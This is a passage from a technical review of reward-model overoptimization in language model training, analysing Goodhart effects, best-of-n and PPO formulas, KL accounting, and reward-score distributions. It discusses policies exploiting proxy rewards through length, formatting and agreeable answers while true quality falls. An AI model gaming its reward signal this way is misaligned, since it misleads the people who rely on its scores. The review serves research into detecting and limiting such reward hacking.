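El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which average gold reward goes to minus infinity as selection gets stricter, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of gold reward. In their example, gold reward is never positive, and very bad responses are exponentially rare. The errors follow power laws, with slightly heavier tails for worse responses. Stricter selection therefore favours ever worse responses, because they are the most likely to have the largest errors. Comparing only the mean and variance of the errors at different quality levels would not reveal the problem.

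*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also drops the independence assumption and compares two kinds of dependence. In the first, gold reward and error are jointly Gaussian with any correlation, and gold reward varies more than the error. Average gold reward then grows without limit, as the straight-line argument for jointly Gaussian rewards implies. The correlation between S and R among the selected responses still shrinks to zero, because selection leaves little variation in S. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*. A vanishing correlation among the top responses therefore does not mean that gold reward has stopped improving.

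In the second case, gold reward is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the worst responses tend to have the largest errors:

P(ε > x, given R) = exp( −R·((x/η)^(k−1) − 1) ) for x above η

Here η is the smallest possible error, and a larger k means a lighter tail. Averaged over all responses, the error follows a power law, P(ε > x) = (η/x)^(k−1). For a high threshold m, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that the average gold reward of responses scoring above m is approximately

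(η/m)^(k−1)

so it falls to zero, its lowest possible value. With independent errors, it would only have returned to its average of 1.

A lighter tail makes this expression fall faster as m rises, and Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that lighter tails do more harm in this example. This conclusion depends on measuring selection by the score threshold m. The fraction of responses scoring above m is also about (η/m)^(k−1), so for every k, selecting the top 1% gives an average gold reward of about 0.01, and best-of-n gives about 2/n when n is large. The tail index therefore doesn't affect the average gold reward at a given level of selection. The decline comes from the link between large errors and low gold reward.

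### Are heavy tails or dependent errors to blame?

Kwa and colleagues doubt that heavy tails explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, and they reason that light-tailed errors independent of gold reward would not cause overoptimization. They therefore think the errors depend on gold reward. For example, a policy that seeks out large errors may produce features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. They also note that better search methods might reveal heavy tails in open reward models, or that the reward models used in 2022 might have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

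Their reasoning has a gap for best-of-n, because a temporary decline doesn't prove that errors depend on gold reward. In the earlier example with a formatting quirk, accuracy fell for a while before recovering, even though the errors were independent and light-tailed.

A fall below the level of random selection is much stronger evidence of dependent errors, because independent errors cannot cause one, whatever their tail. Three of the reward models that Gui and colleagues tested on the MBPP+ programming problems produced such a fall. Their errors must have depended on whether the program was correct, however one rescales the scores. Incorrect programs with top scores tended to be longer than other incorrect programs and more often had text outside the code block, although Gui and colleagues do not claim that these features caused the high scores.

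Gao and colleagues measured a decline in gold reward under reinforcement learning, which is also evidence of dependence because independent errors never make gold reward fall under exact tilting. This evidence is weaker because practical training only approximates the tilted policy.

Extremal Goodhart and the known biases of reward models also give reason to expect dependence. For example, a bias towards confident or agreeable answers matters most when those answers are wrong.

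None of this rules out heavy tails, because a rare heavy-tailed component could go undetected in any sample small enough to label. The two problems can also occur together, as in the example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang. But heavy tails alone cannot reproduce the whole best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, R(d) = d(α − βd). The formula becomes negative once d exceeds α/β, whereas gold reward under best-of-n never falls below its starting value of zero if errors are independent.

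## Deriving the fitted formulas from assumptions

Gao and colleagues fitted the formulas d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning. Both subtract a loss term from a rising term, αd. The rising term follows from weak assumptions about the scores. Deriving the loss term also requires assuming that mean gold reward bends downwards as the proxy score increases.

### The rising term

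A small tilt λ raises gold reward by about λ·Cov(R, S) and costs about λ²σ²/2 nats, where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy score. The gold-reward curve therefore starts with slope

α = √2 · ρσ_R

where ρ is the correlation between R and S and σ_R the standard deviation of R. This holds for any score distribution that has a tilted policy. Beyond the start, the upper tail matters, much as it does for best-of-n: normal scores keep proxy reward proportional to d, and heavier tails bend it upwards.

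Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the gain in S from tilting is exactly the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, divided by λ. They say this disproves √K scaling. But the √K law is a special case of their identity. For normal scores, both divergences equal K and λ = √(2K)/σ, so the gain is 2K/λ = σ√(2K).

They also derived an exact expression for the gold reward lost by tilting towards S instead of R. Because it contains the factor exp(λε), they conclude that the harm from a given error grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. But the loss depends on how the error varies with gold reward, so errors that are independent of R cause no loss at a given λ, however large they are.

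Other papers give bounds but not the curve itself. The falling term in Mroueh's bound comes from an assumption, as explained earlier. For best-of-n, he instead assumed that the proxy is always within a fixed distance of the gold reward. The error term is then added to the ceiling, so the bound never starts to fall. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* argues that some intermediate λ balances a √K-type limit on the gain against a term for the proxy's estimation error.

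### A calibration curve that gives the best-of-n formula

Suppose proxy scores are normal with mean zero and variance σ², and the mean gold reward at score s is

as − bs²

plus a constant, with a and b positive. Tilting moves the mean of S to m = λσ² and leaves its variance at σ². The average of S² therefore rises by m², and gold reward rises by am − bm². Since K = λ²σ²/2, the shift m equals σ√2·d, and

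gain in average R = √2·aσ·d − 2bσ²·d²

This is exactly d(α − βd), with α = √2·aσ and β = 2bσ². Gold reward peaks when the average proxy score m reaches the vertex of the parabola, at a/(2b). For normal scores, no other calibration curve gives the formula exactly, because a function's averages over normal distributions with every possible mean determine the function.

Best-of-n gives the same result to leading order, since its average score is close to σ√2·d for large n. With σ = 1, a = 1 and b = 1/4, the gains in gold reward are:

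| n | K (nats) | Tilting | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.11 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | −0.05 | 0.37 |

Best-of-n does better than tilting at every K, partly because its selected scores vary less. At n = 32 their standard deviation is about 0.5, while under tilting it stays at 1. Gold reward is a downward-bending parabola in the score, so any spread around the average score lowers the average gold reward. The formula still matches the best-of-n values in the last column to within 0.02, with α = 1.51 and β = 0.48 instead of the 1.41 and 0.50 that hold for tilting.

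We would therefore expect a good fit in the 2022 experiment if scores were roughly normal and the calibration curve had a single smooth bend. The fit is little evidence about extreme scores, because even at n = 60,000 the average winning score is only about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. If the gold reward has a minimum, it also cannot keep falling along a parabola indefinitely.

### Two possible sources of the bend

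Errors that vary more for bad responses can produce such a curve. Suppose gold reward is normal with mean zero and variance σ_R², and a response with gold reward r has a normal error with mean zero and variance τ²(1 − cr), where c is small and positive. (The variance would be negative for r above 1/c, but such responses are too rare to matter.) Averaging exp(λε) over the errors at a given r gives exp(λ²τ²(1 − cr)/2). Tilting by S then has the same effect on gold reward as tilting by R with strength λ − cτ²λ²/2, so

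gain in average R = σ_R²·(λ − cτ²λ²/2)

This is an exact parabola in λ, and d is roughly proportional to λ. With σ_R² = 1, τ² = 3 and c = 0.1, the gain in gold reward peaks at 1.67 at 15 nats and returns to zero at 67 nats. The KL at that zero is 4.4 times the KL at the peak, close to the factor of 4 in the best-of-n formula. The error variance in this example falls by only 10% for each standard deviation of quality.

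A judge with the wrong target can also cause a decline in gold reward. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied a model whose answers are normally distributed numbers. Gold reward is minus the squared distance from the correct answer, and proxy reward is minus the squared distance from the judge's target. Soft best-of-n selects one of n answers.

For large n this approaches exponential tilting, and the calculation is short. Suppose the answers have mean 0 and variance 1, the correct answer is 1 and the judge's target is 2. Tilting moves the average answer a fraction w = 2λ/(1 + 2λ) of the way to the target and reduces the variance to 1 − w, so

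mean squared error = (2w − 1)² + 1 − w

The error starts at 2, falls to 0.44 at w = 0.625 and then rises towards 1. Gold reward loses part of its gain and levels off, whereas in the best-of-n formula it falls without limit. A small misalignment causes no decline in this example, because the reduced variance outweighs it. The error starts to rise only if the judge's target is above about 1.37.

Halder and Pehlevan likewise found that performance improves steadily as n grows if the judge is close enough to the truth, but peaks at a finite n if the judge is poor. At a fixed n and λ, the best target generally differs from the correct answer, partly because selection covers only part of the distance to the target, so a target slightly beyond the correct answer can compensate. They also found a best n and a best λ on grade-school mathematics problems, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B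 to write answers and other models to score them.

### The logarithmic formula

With normal scores and a quadratic calibration curve, ideal reinforcement learning would follow the best-of-n formula. The logarithmic formula must therefore have another source.

A different calibration curve could produce the logarithmic formula, but it would not explain why PPO and best-of-n differ. If mean gold reward at high scores followed s(A − B ln s), with constants A and B, tilting would produce nearly d(α − β ln d), except close to the origin. Best-of-n selects from the same reference outputs, so it would follow nearly the same curve. Gao and colleagues measured clearly different curves for the two methods, so the difference must come from how PPO changes the policy.

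Wasted KL alone would not explain the difference. If only a fixed fraction f of PPO's KL divergence went into raising the score, α would be multiplied by √f and β by f. The parabola would be wider, but its peak would have the same height.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward removes KL from the comparison. Gao and colleagues found that, on this plot, reinforcement learning initially needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but then reached a higher peak. A method that only reweights responses by score can't peak much higher than best-of-n. In the example with a = 1 and b = 1/4, no such method can gain more than 1.25, the top of the parabola, and best-of-n gains 1.19.

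PPO therefore probably changes which responses occur at a given score, which gives it its own calibration curve. The proxy score under reinforcement learning eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. If it did so throughout, the logarithmic formula would mean that gold reward under PPO, plotted against proxy score, bends more gently than a parabola. This restates the fit in terms of scores, but neither it nor the derivations above explain why PPO should produce a logarithm.

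### What α and β measure

The calculation supports only part of Gao and colleagues' interpretation. They attribute the shortfall in α to noise, and β mostly to the reward model failing outside its training distribution.

For best-of-n and tilting, α reflects how well S and R agree on ordinary reference outputs. Both noise and a consistent preference for long answers lower that agreement. Gao and colleagues similarly note that a trait that accompanies quality without causing it would look much like noise in their experiments. A low α therefore does not show that more labels per comparison would help.

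The coefficient β measures how sharply the calibration curve bends, and the bend can lie inside the training distribution. Best-of-n returns only responses that the reference policy can produce, and the proxies were trained on pairs of responses sampled from that policy. The 90,000 training comparisons contained at most 180,000 responses, of which about 180 would rank in the top 0.1% for their prompts. The responses that best-of-n selects at n = 1,000 are therefore rare in the training data, but similar ones do occur there. PPO can reach responses that are better described as outside the training distribution.

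In the reinforcement learning formula, α is instead the gold reward at K = 1 nat, because ln 1 = 0. A single α worked for every proxy size, so the fitted curves all pass through the same point at 1 nat. This does not show that the proxies were equally noisy, because if K were measured in bits, the fitted values of α would depend on β and would no longer be equal.

The choice of formula also changes the predicted benefit of training in rounds. With k rounds of length d/k and constant coefficients, the best-of-n formula gives a total gain of

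d(α − βd/k)

As k increases, this approaches αd, so retraining removes the loss due to β. The logarithmic formula instead predicts a gain that grows without limit.

### Rarely compared responses

A reward model can also give its highest scores to the wrong responses because it was trained on too few comparisons involving them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) illustrate this in *Iterative Data Smoothing* with three responses whose gold rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the third response wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, its best-fitting score is infinite, because raising the score always improves the fit. A policy optimized without limit then always returns the third response, whose gold reward is 0.

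In practice, training stops while the scores are still finite, and average gold reward can then rise before it falls as λ increases. Suppose the fitted scores are 1, 0 and 4, and the reference policy gives the third response once in 1,000 times and the other two equally often. Average gold reward rises from 0.50 to 0.73 at λ = 1.3, then falls to 0.06 at λ = 3. The third response does little harm at first because it is rare, which may also explain why it appears in only one comparison in the dataset.

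Zhu and colleagues propose replacing each label, after every pass through the data, with a mixture of the old label and the reward model's prediction. Scores for frequently compared pairs still approach their true values, while rarely compared responses stay near their starting scores. They tested this with PPO, using a policy with 125 million parameters, proxy reward models with up to 3 billion, and a 6-billion-parameter gold model that produced noisy labels. Gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with standard training but kept rising with smoothed labels.

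Random labels cannot fully explain the 2022 curves, because the gold model in that experiment labelled every pair without noise. In the three-response example, a noiseless label would always have favoured the first response. Thin coverage could still matter, since a network has to estimate the scores of unusual responses from those of more common ones. Zhu and colleagues say that bias may contribute in addition to variance.

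Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that when the scores of N independently trained reward models are averaged, the tilted policy's gold reward differs from its ideal value by an error that shrinks as 1/√N. Their proof assumes that the models' scores are correct on average. If all the models share a preference for long answers, averaging does not remove it.

### A joint law for comparisons and KL

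The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived from the number of comparisons, M, combines with the √K ceiling in a single formula:

gain in average R ≤ σ_R √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

As before, gold rewards are independent and normal, and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The limit holds for any use of the comparisons, because they contain no information about responses that never appear in them. The extra 1 allows for a fallback response when none of the compared responses is relevant.

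They also showed that a policy can come close to this limit. Their method chooses about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which reveals their full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the relevant ones at random and returns the best, which uses at most K nats. When both K and the number of relevant responses are large, the gain is at least about σ_R√(2·min{K, ln(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by the share of comparisons they win works almost as well.

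In the fits described earlier, √(ln M) fit the data clearly better than ln M for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, ln M fit slightly better, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951.

Each fit had a free intercept and slope, so these fits test the shape of the law but not its size. If p were 1, the limit at M = 300,000, the largest M tested, would be 5.2 standard deviations, more than the 3.8 that best-of-8,192 could gain with a perfect proxy. The data limit could therefore matter in this experiment only if p were much smaller. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons generalize across prompts, and no separate measurement determines its value. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results do not show the effect of adding comparisons per prompt.

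The authors recommend a KL budget of about ln(pM) and warn that a larger one risks overoptimization. However, the bound is flat beyond that budget, so it predicts a ceiling on gold reward but does not explain why gold reward would fall.

The law can be combined with the best-of-n formula by assuming that the peak lies at K = ln(pM) and that α stays constant. Since the peak is at d = α/(2β), β must fall in proportion to 1/√(ln(pM)). With p = 1, going from 2,000 to 90,000 comparisons would lower β by only 18%. The scatter in the fitted coefficients could easily hide a change that small, which may be why Gao and colleagues found no clear trend with data size.

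## Why reinforcement learning spends more KL than best-of-n

In the 2022 experiment, PPO needed far more KL divergence (K) than best-of-n to raise gold reward, and also more to make it fall again. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two methods search. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, so K grows roughly with ln n. Each PPO step starts from the policy the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate, and without a KL penalty K grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

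PPO used more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, which is a sign of inefficiency. The growth rates don't show this on their own, because samples and training steps are different controls. If λ rose linearly during training, the K of a perfect learner would also grow quadratically, as λ²σ²/2 for normally distributed scores. When plotted against proxy reward instead of K, the gold-reward curves of the two methods look much more alike, though PPO's peaks higher.

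### The ideal policy would not need more KL

The exponentially tilted policy has the highest possible average proxy reward at any K, so an exact solution of KL-regularized reinforcement learning would need no more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward. Yet Yang and colleagues note that best-of-n often beats trained policies in practice. When Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting on the same pools of responses, gold reward still grew as √(ln M) with the number of comparisons. PPO's excess KL must therefore come from the training rather than the objective.

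The excess has an exact size. Suppose a trained policy p has the same average proxy score as the tilted policy p_λ, whose own divergence from the reference policy is K_λ. The identity that proves the tilted policy optimal then gives

K − K_λ = KL(p ‖ p_λ)

The extra KL is the divergence between the trained policy and the ideal policy with the same average score.

### Splitting KL by score

The probability of a response is the probability of its score, p(s), times the probability of that response among all responses with the same score, p(y|s). The logarithm in the definition of K therefore splits into two terms:

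K = Σ p(s) ln( p(s)/p₀(s) ) + Σ p(s) · KL( p(y|s) ‖ p₀(y|s) )

The first sum, the *score part*, measures how far the distribution of scores has moved. The second, the *within-score part*, measures how much the mix of equally scored responses has changed. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) gives the same split for groups of outcomes with equal reward. It notes that moving probability within a group doesn't change the reward, so an ideal optimizer keeps the original proportions within each group.

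Best-of-n and tilting use only the score, so their within-score part is zero. It is positive whenever training changes style, length or wording in a way that the proxy ignores. The tilted policy has the reference policy's mix at every score, so the excess splits in the same way:

K = K_λ + KL(scores under p ‖ scores under p_λ) + within-score part

A trained policy can therefore exceed the ideal KL only by having a different score distribution from the tilted policy or by changing the mix of responses at a given score.

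Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses a small example that makes the second way easy to see. The reference policy has five possible answers. Three are correct, with probabilities 10%, 22% and 18%, and two are wrong, with 25% each. These three policies are always correct:

| Policy | Score part | Within-score part | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three correct answers, in their original proportions | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
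| Always the most common correct answer | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.51 |
| Always the rarest correct answer | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.30 |

The reward is the same in every row, but K varies by a factor of more than three.

Long responses offer far more room for such changes. Suppose the reference policy opens 5% of its responses with a stock phrase, the trained policy opens 95% of them with it, and the phrase doesn't affect the proxy reward. This change alone adds 2.65 nats of KL, about as much as best-of-38. Small changes also add up over tokens. If a 400-token response contains a choice between two equally good words at every token, and training moves each choice from 50:50 to 60:40, the total is 8 nats. Best-of-n would need more than 8,000 samples to reach that KL.

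The within-score part can also interfere with a KL penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies the split to right and wrong answers in an analysis of reinforcement learning with noisy checkers. If the policy has drifted far in how it distributes probability among correct answers, those answers incur a larger KL penalty, which pushes the policy towards wrong ones.

### How training changes the mix

Gradient ascent can change the proportions of equally good answers even when nothing goes wrong. Take a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each response. Gradient ascent on the average score raises a response's logit at the rate

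p(y) · (S(y) − average S)

Gradient ascent raises the logit of a response y at a rate of p(y)(S(y) − average S), whereas tilting raises it at a rate of S(y) − average S. Under gradient ascent, the most common of several equally good responses therefore gains fastest, and its lead grows.

In the five-answer example, gradient ascent to 98% accuracy changes the proportions of the three correct answers from 20:44:36 to about 6:72:22. K is then 0.77 nats, compared with 0.60 for the tilted policy at the same accuracy. With further training, nearly all the probability goes to the most common correct answer, and K approaches 1.51. This calculation has no sampling noise and only one prompt, so the path of training alone can produce excess K.

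Without a KL penalty, as in most of the 2022 PPO runs, nothing restores the original proportions. Dymetman notes that every policy that gives only correct answers has the same average reward, so plain policy-gradient training does not favor one over another. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, not from the reference policy.

The penalized runs had higher proxy reward at a given K, as expected if the penalty had reduced the within-score part. Their gold reward was no better, so reducing this part doesn't necessarily produce better answers.

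The roughly quadratic growth of K suggests that most of PPO's movement was in a steady direction, since purely random movement would make K grow in proportion to the number of steps. Sampling noise could still cause some random movement, because each update reinforces every word of a high-scoring response, including the irrelevant ones.

### Other possible causes

**Loss of variety.** A policy that always gives the same 100-token response has a K of 69 nats if that response's reference probability is 10⁻³⁰, whatever its score. Training rarely goes that far, but Dymetman cites growing evidence that models trained on right-or-wrong rewards lose variety, becoming more accurate on a single attempt but solving fewer problems over many attempts, sometimes fewer than the original model. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) notes that K becomes very large when a policy favours responses that the original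 model almost never gives.

A KL penalty doesn't always prevent this loss, because a real network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. Dymetman compares two more policies in the same five-answer example. One is 98% accurate but gives a single answer 88% of the time, with a K of 1.22 nats. The other is 93% accurate and nearly keeps the original proportions, with a K of 0.44 nats. The first policy scores higher on the regularized objective once λ exceeds about 16.

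**Shared parameters.** One set of weights serves every prompt, so an update that raises scores on one prompt can change the wording on another. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) trained a small GPT-2 model to imitate the best-of-n distribution when writing positive movie reviews. The model came closer to best-of-n than models trained with PPO or DPO did, but best-of-n still had the best trade-off between reward and KL. Because the model was trained to match best-of-n, the remaining gap must come from the approximation. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of shared weights from incomplete training or errors in estimating reward ranks.

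*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest test of whether the route taken by training affects K. Its method repeatedly trains a policy to imitate best-of-2 applied to an *anchor*, an earlier version of the policy. Using Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the researchers either replaced the anchor every 50 steps or moved it a little at every step. Reward rose equally fast in both runs, but K was much lower with the smoothly moving anchor. Both runs used the same reward model and starting policy, so the difference came from the route.

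Sessa and colleagues also report that their method achieved a better trade-off than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, at four penalty strengths. That result is harder to interpret because their method optimized the rank of a response, while REINFORCE optimized its raw score.

Reinforcement learning may spend extra KL because a run that stops early or converges poorly ends away from the tilted policy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with an algorithm that learns the value of each token choice, using several penalty strengths on two standard datasets. The two algorithms' curves of proxy reward against K were almost the same, and the differences looked mostly like noise. PPO's update rule is therefore unlikely to explain all of the excess, although both algorithms could share a weakness.

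*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that its new method, which measures distance from a blend of the original and current policies, gets higher reward at lower KL than other online methods on three datasets. But the paper's plots use the distance from this blend for the new method, so they don't show how far its policy moved from the original one.

**Uneven KL across prompts.** Suppose two prompts have normally distributed scores with the same spread. Because proxy reward grows with √K, using 8 nats on one prompt and none on the other raises average proxy reward only as much as using 2 nats on each. The uneven split therefore uses an average of 4 nats for a gain that needs only 2. This inefficiency belongs to the score part of the excess. Measuring it requires K for each prompt, but the published curves are averages over prompts.

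The true KL gap between PPO and best-of-n may be larger than the 2022 plots show, because the usual formula gives only an upper bound on the KL of best-of-n. For long, varied answers, the bound should be close to the true KL.

### Evidence from recent experiments

There still appears to be no direct comparison of PPO, GRPO (a popular variant that scores each response against others for the same prompt) and best-of-n at equal K. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) has the closest recent experiment. It optimized the same reward models with best-of-256 and with a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO, using policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The two methods were not matched on KL, because best-of-256 uses at most 4.5 nats, while the KL of the trained policies was limited only by a small KL penalty and the 600 steps of training.

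Reinforcement learning changed the responses in ways that best-of-n did not. In one pairing of policy and reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the gap between proxy and gold reward by the end of training, while best-of-n showed no such effect. In another, the average response grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Such changes add a lot of KL, but the within-score part is not necessarily large, because the reward models partly rewarded the changes.

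In another test from the same experiment, the reward models gave about the same score to responses that accepted a user's wrong suggestion as to those that didn't. Training hardly changed the tendency to follow a wrong suggestion, which stayed within 9 percentage points of its starting value in every pairing. Traits that barely affect the score therefore don't always drift, at least when there is a KL penalty. Measuring the within-score part directly would show how much of the excess it explains.

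Within-score changes may also have produced PPO's higher peak in 2022, and they need not have used much KL. By the √K ceiling, raising gold reward by half a standard deviation among equally scored responses takes at least 0.125 nats. A few changes that raised gold reward could account for the higher peak, even if most of the extra KL went into changes that didn't affect it.

### Choosing a common yardstick

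Because of this split, two policies with the same K can differ greatly in how much of it went into raising the score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using K to compare how much different methods optimize. K is still useful as a measure of change. Beirami and colleagues treat a small K as a sign that a policy has kept most of the original model's abilities, and Lambert considers comparisons between best-of-n and PPO valid in some contexts because K can be measured for both. A plot of reward against K therefore shows the reward each method achieves for a given amount of change.

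Proxy score is the most direct alternative to KL when both methods use the same reward model. Its scale depends on the reward model, so comparisons between reward models require a common unit. Wang and colleagues standardized their scores and calculated the share of the proxy gain that gold reward did not match. In one training run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. It would stay constant if the rewards were jointly Gaussian and training did not change the mix of responses at each score. Two policies with the same average score can also have different score distributions. For example, one may improve every response while the other produces a few extreme ones.

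**Win rate** avoids the problem of units because it depends only on rank. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* argues that it is often a more natural objective than average reward. It also gives a simple conversion. Best-of-n has a win rate of W = n/(n+1) on the proxy when scores are distinct, so a trained policy with win rate W is as strong as best-of-n with

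n = W/(1 − W)

A policy with a 98% win rate matches best-of-49, which uses at most 2.9 nats. If the trained policy's K is 12 nats, it has used at least 9 nats more than best-of-n for the same win rate. The conversion from W to n becomes unreliable close to 100%, where a small error in W causes a large change in n.

The choice between average reward and win rate can also change the ranking of methods. Amini and colleagues plotted each measure against K and counted the share of the best trade-offs that came from each fine-tuning method. DPO's share was 42% on one plot and 10% on the other, while PPO's was 4% and 33%.

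The score part of K excludes within-score changes. For right-or-wrong rewards, it can be calculated from just the accuracy before and after training. Raising accuracy on a prompt from 50% to 98% takes 0.60 nats, and any further KL on that prompt comes from within-score changes. For continuous scores, the score part is much harder to estimate, because a trained policy often scores higher than every reference response in the sample.

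**Other divergences** do not solve the problem, because they also count changes among equally scored responses. They mainly differ in how they weigh large changes. Mroueh derived upper bounds for best-of-n that are exact for continuous scores:

| Divergence | n = 64 | n = 1,000 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 3.2 | 5.9 | none |
| Total variation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1.51 | 1.87 | 2 |
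| Chi-squared | 31 | 499 | none |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It limits how much accuracy can change, but it is already close to its maximum at n = 64, so it barely distinguishes strong from very strong optimization. Chi-squared is the average, under the reference policy, of the squared relative change in probability. It keeps growing, roughly as n/2, but a few rare responses that become common can dominate it.

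## How reward scores and errors are distributed in language model outputs

Models of overoptimization depend on assumptions about the reference policy's responses, such as that their scores are normally distributed or that their errors are independent. Researchers have tested these assumptions by measuring the distribution of scores for one prompt, the distribution of errors, and the calibration curve. Each measurement requires different data and is used to answer a different question.

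### Scores, errors and calibration curves

The score distribution is the easiest to measure, because measuring it requires only a pool of responses and a reward model. It determines how fast proxy reward grows with n and how much KL divergence a given tilt λ produces, but it is not enough to predict whether gold reward will fall.

Measuring the error ε = S − R requires the proxy score S and the true reward R for every response, in the same units. Doubling every proxy score leaves the ranking unchanged but changes ε for almost every response. The problem is smaller when answers are either right or wrong. A wrong answer has R = 0, so its error equals its score, and the ratio between the spreads of right and wrong answers' scores doesn't depend on the units. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each level. If errors are independent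 of correctness, the slope at high scores shows what kind of tail the errors have.

The calibration curve Q(u) requires gold labels but no common units, and it determines gold reward under best-of-n exactly. However, its resolution is limited by the number of responses per prompt. In a pool of N responses to a prompt, a single response represents all ranks above 1 − 1/N, so the pool cannot show how Q varies within that range. This range is the top 3% for a pool of 32, the top 0.4% for 256 and the top 0.01% for 10,000. Adding prompts makes the average for the top response more precise but does not divide the range any further.

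### Tools for examining a tail

A *Q–Q plot* compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a reference distribution, such as the normal. If the points lie on a straight line, the shapes match. If they bend upwards at the top, the upper tail is heavier than the reference distribution's. The R² of a straight-line fit is a weak measure of how well the shapes match, because two sorted lists always rise together. Uniformly distributed scores, which have no tails, have an R² of 0.955 against a normal distribution.

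*Skewness* is the average cubed difference from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is zero for a symmetric distribution, 2 for an exponential one, and usually negative when the longer tail is on the left. A few very low scores can make it strongly negative, so it does not reliably describe the upper tail.

The *Hill estimator* is used to check for power-law tails, P(S > x) ∝ x^(−a). It divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)-th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios to estimate 1/a. If the estimate stays about the same over a wide range of k, the tail may follow a power law.

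The ratios depend on where zero lies, which is arbitrary for a reward model. If the top three scores are 8, 6 and 5 and the fourth is 4, the estimate of a is 2.3. Adding ten points to every score raises the estimate to 6.6.

### The shape of the scores

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails by using the Starling 7B-alpha reward model to score 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from Llama 7B-chat. The scores were close to normal with some left skew, and the Hill estimate did not stabilize, so there was no sign of a heavy tail. Each response began with five random tokens, so the distribution combines scores from many different openings rather than showing the scores for one prompt.

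Scores for random text were harder to interpret. On 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, Starling's scores had a slight right skew and a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. One outlier on an exponential Q–Q plot suggested a heavy tail, but the rest of the evidence was compatible with a light one. A smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter reward model gave random strings approximately normal scores. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama sample because a real language model is a more reasonable reference policy than random tokens.

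Sampling rarely reaches the most extreme scores, so an automated search also looked for token sequences that Starling rated highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above Llama's average, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340 nats. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only 0.02 points of proxy reward. The search therefore found nothing like catastrophic Goodhart, where a policy gains enormous proxy reward for little KL divergence, but it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

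Two other studies covered narrower sets of responses. Faria and Smith report that the scores of a reference model's responses to a prompt look like a mixture of normal distributions. Such a mixture could arise if right and wrong answers, or two ways of solving a problem, had different typical scores.

In two even narrower examples, Li and colleagues found that a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores. In each, all 5,000 responses continued the same partial answer to a competition mathematics problem, written by a language model with 1 billion parameters. The main part of each distribution was irregular, and the distributions for nine other partial answers were strongly skewed. Responses to a full prompt can begin in many ways. If scores vary more after some openings than others, the combined upper tail can be heavier than that of a normal distribution with the same overall spread.

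Reward scores are often skewed left. *AdaBoN* (2025) reports this for some reward models, and Aouad and colleagues found negative skewness in their gold scores. Yano and colleagues used six reward models and measured skewness separately for right and wrong answers. Skewness was negative in 20 of 24 cases, and as low as −1.6, for answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to two mathematics benchmarks. It was between −0.41 and 0.35 for answers by the weaker Pythia-12B. The same reward models scored both sets of answers, so the shape of the score distribution also depends on the problems and on which model writes the answers.

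Yano and colleagues also tested whether particular families of distributions fitted the reward scores of Pythia's answers to each problem. With one Skywork reward model, a normal distribution passed the test on 45% of problems for right answers and 23% for wrong ones. A skew-normal distribution, which adds a parameter for asymmetry, passed on 65% and 43%.

Scores that cluster below a ceiling are skewed left and have a thinner upper tail than a normal distribution, which could help explain the slight bend in the 2022 proxy curves.

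### Why light-tailed scores do not prove light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues treat light-tailed scores as strong evidence of light-tailed errors, while noting that exceptions are possible. The inference is valid if the gold reward R is bounded, because the score S and the error ε then differ by a limited amount and have the same kind of tails. It is also valid if R and ε are independent, because a heavy upper tail in the errors would then produce a heavy upper tail in the scores.

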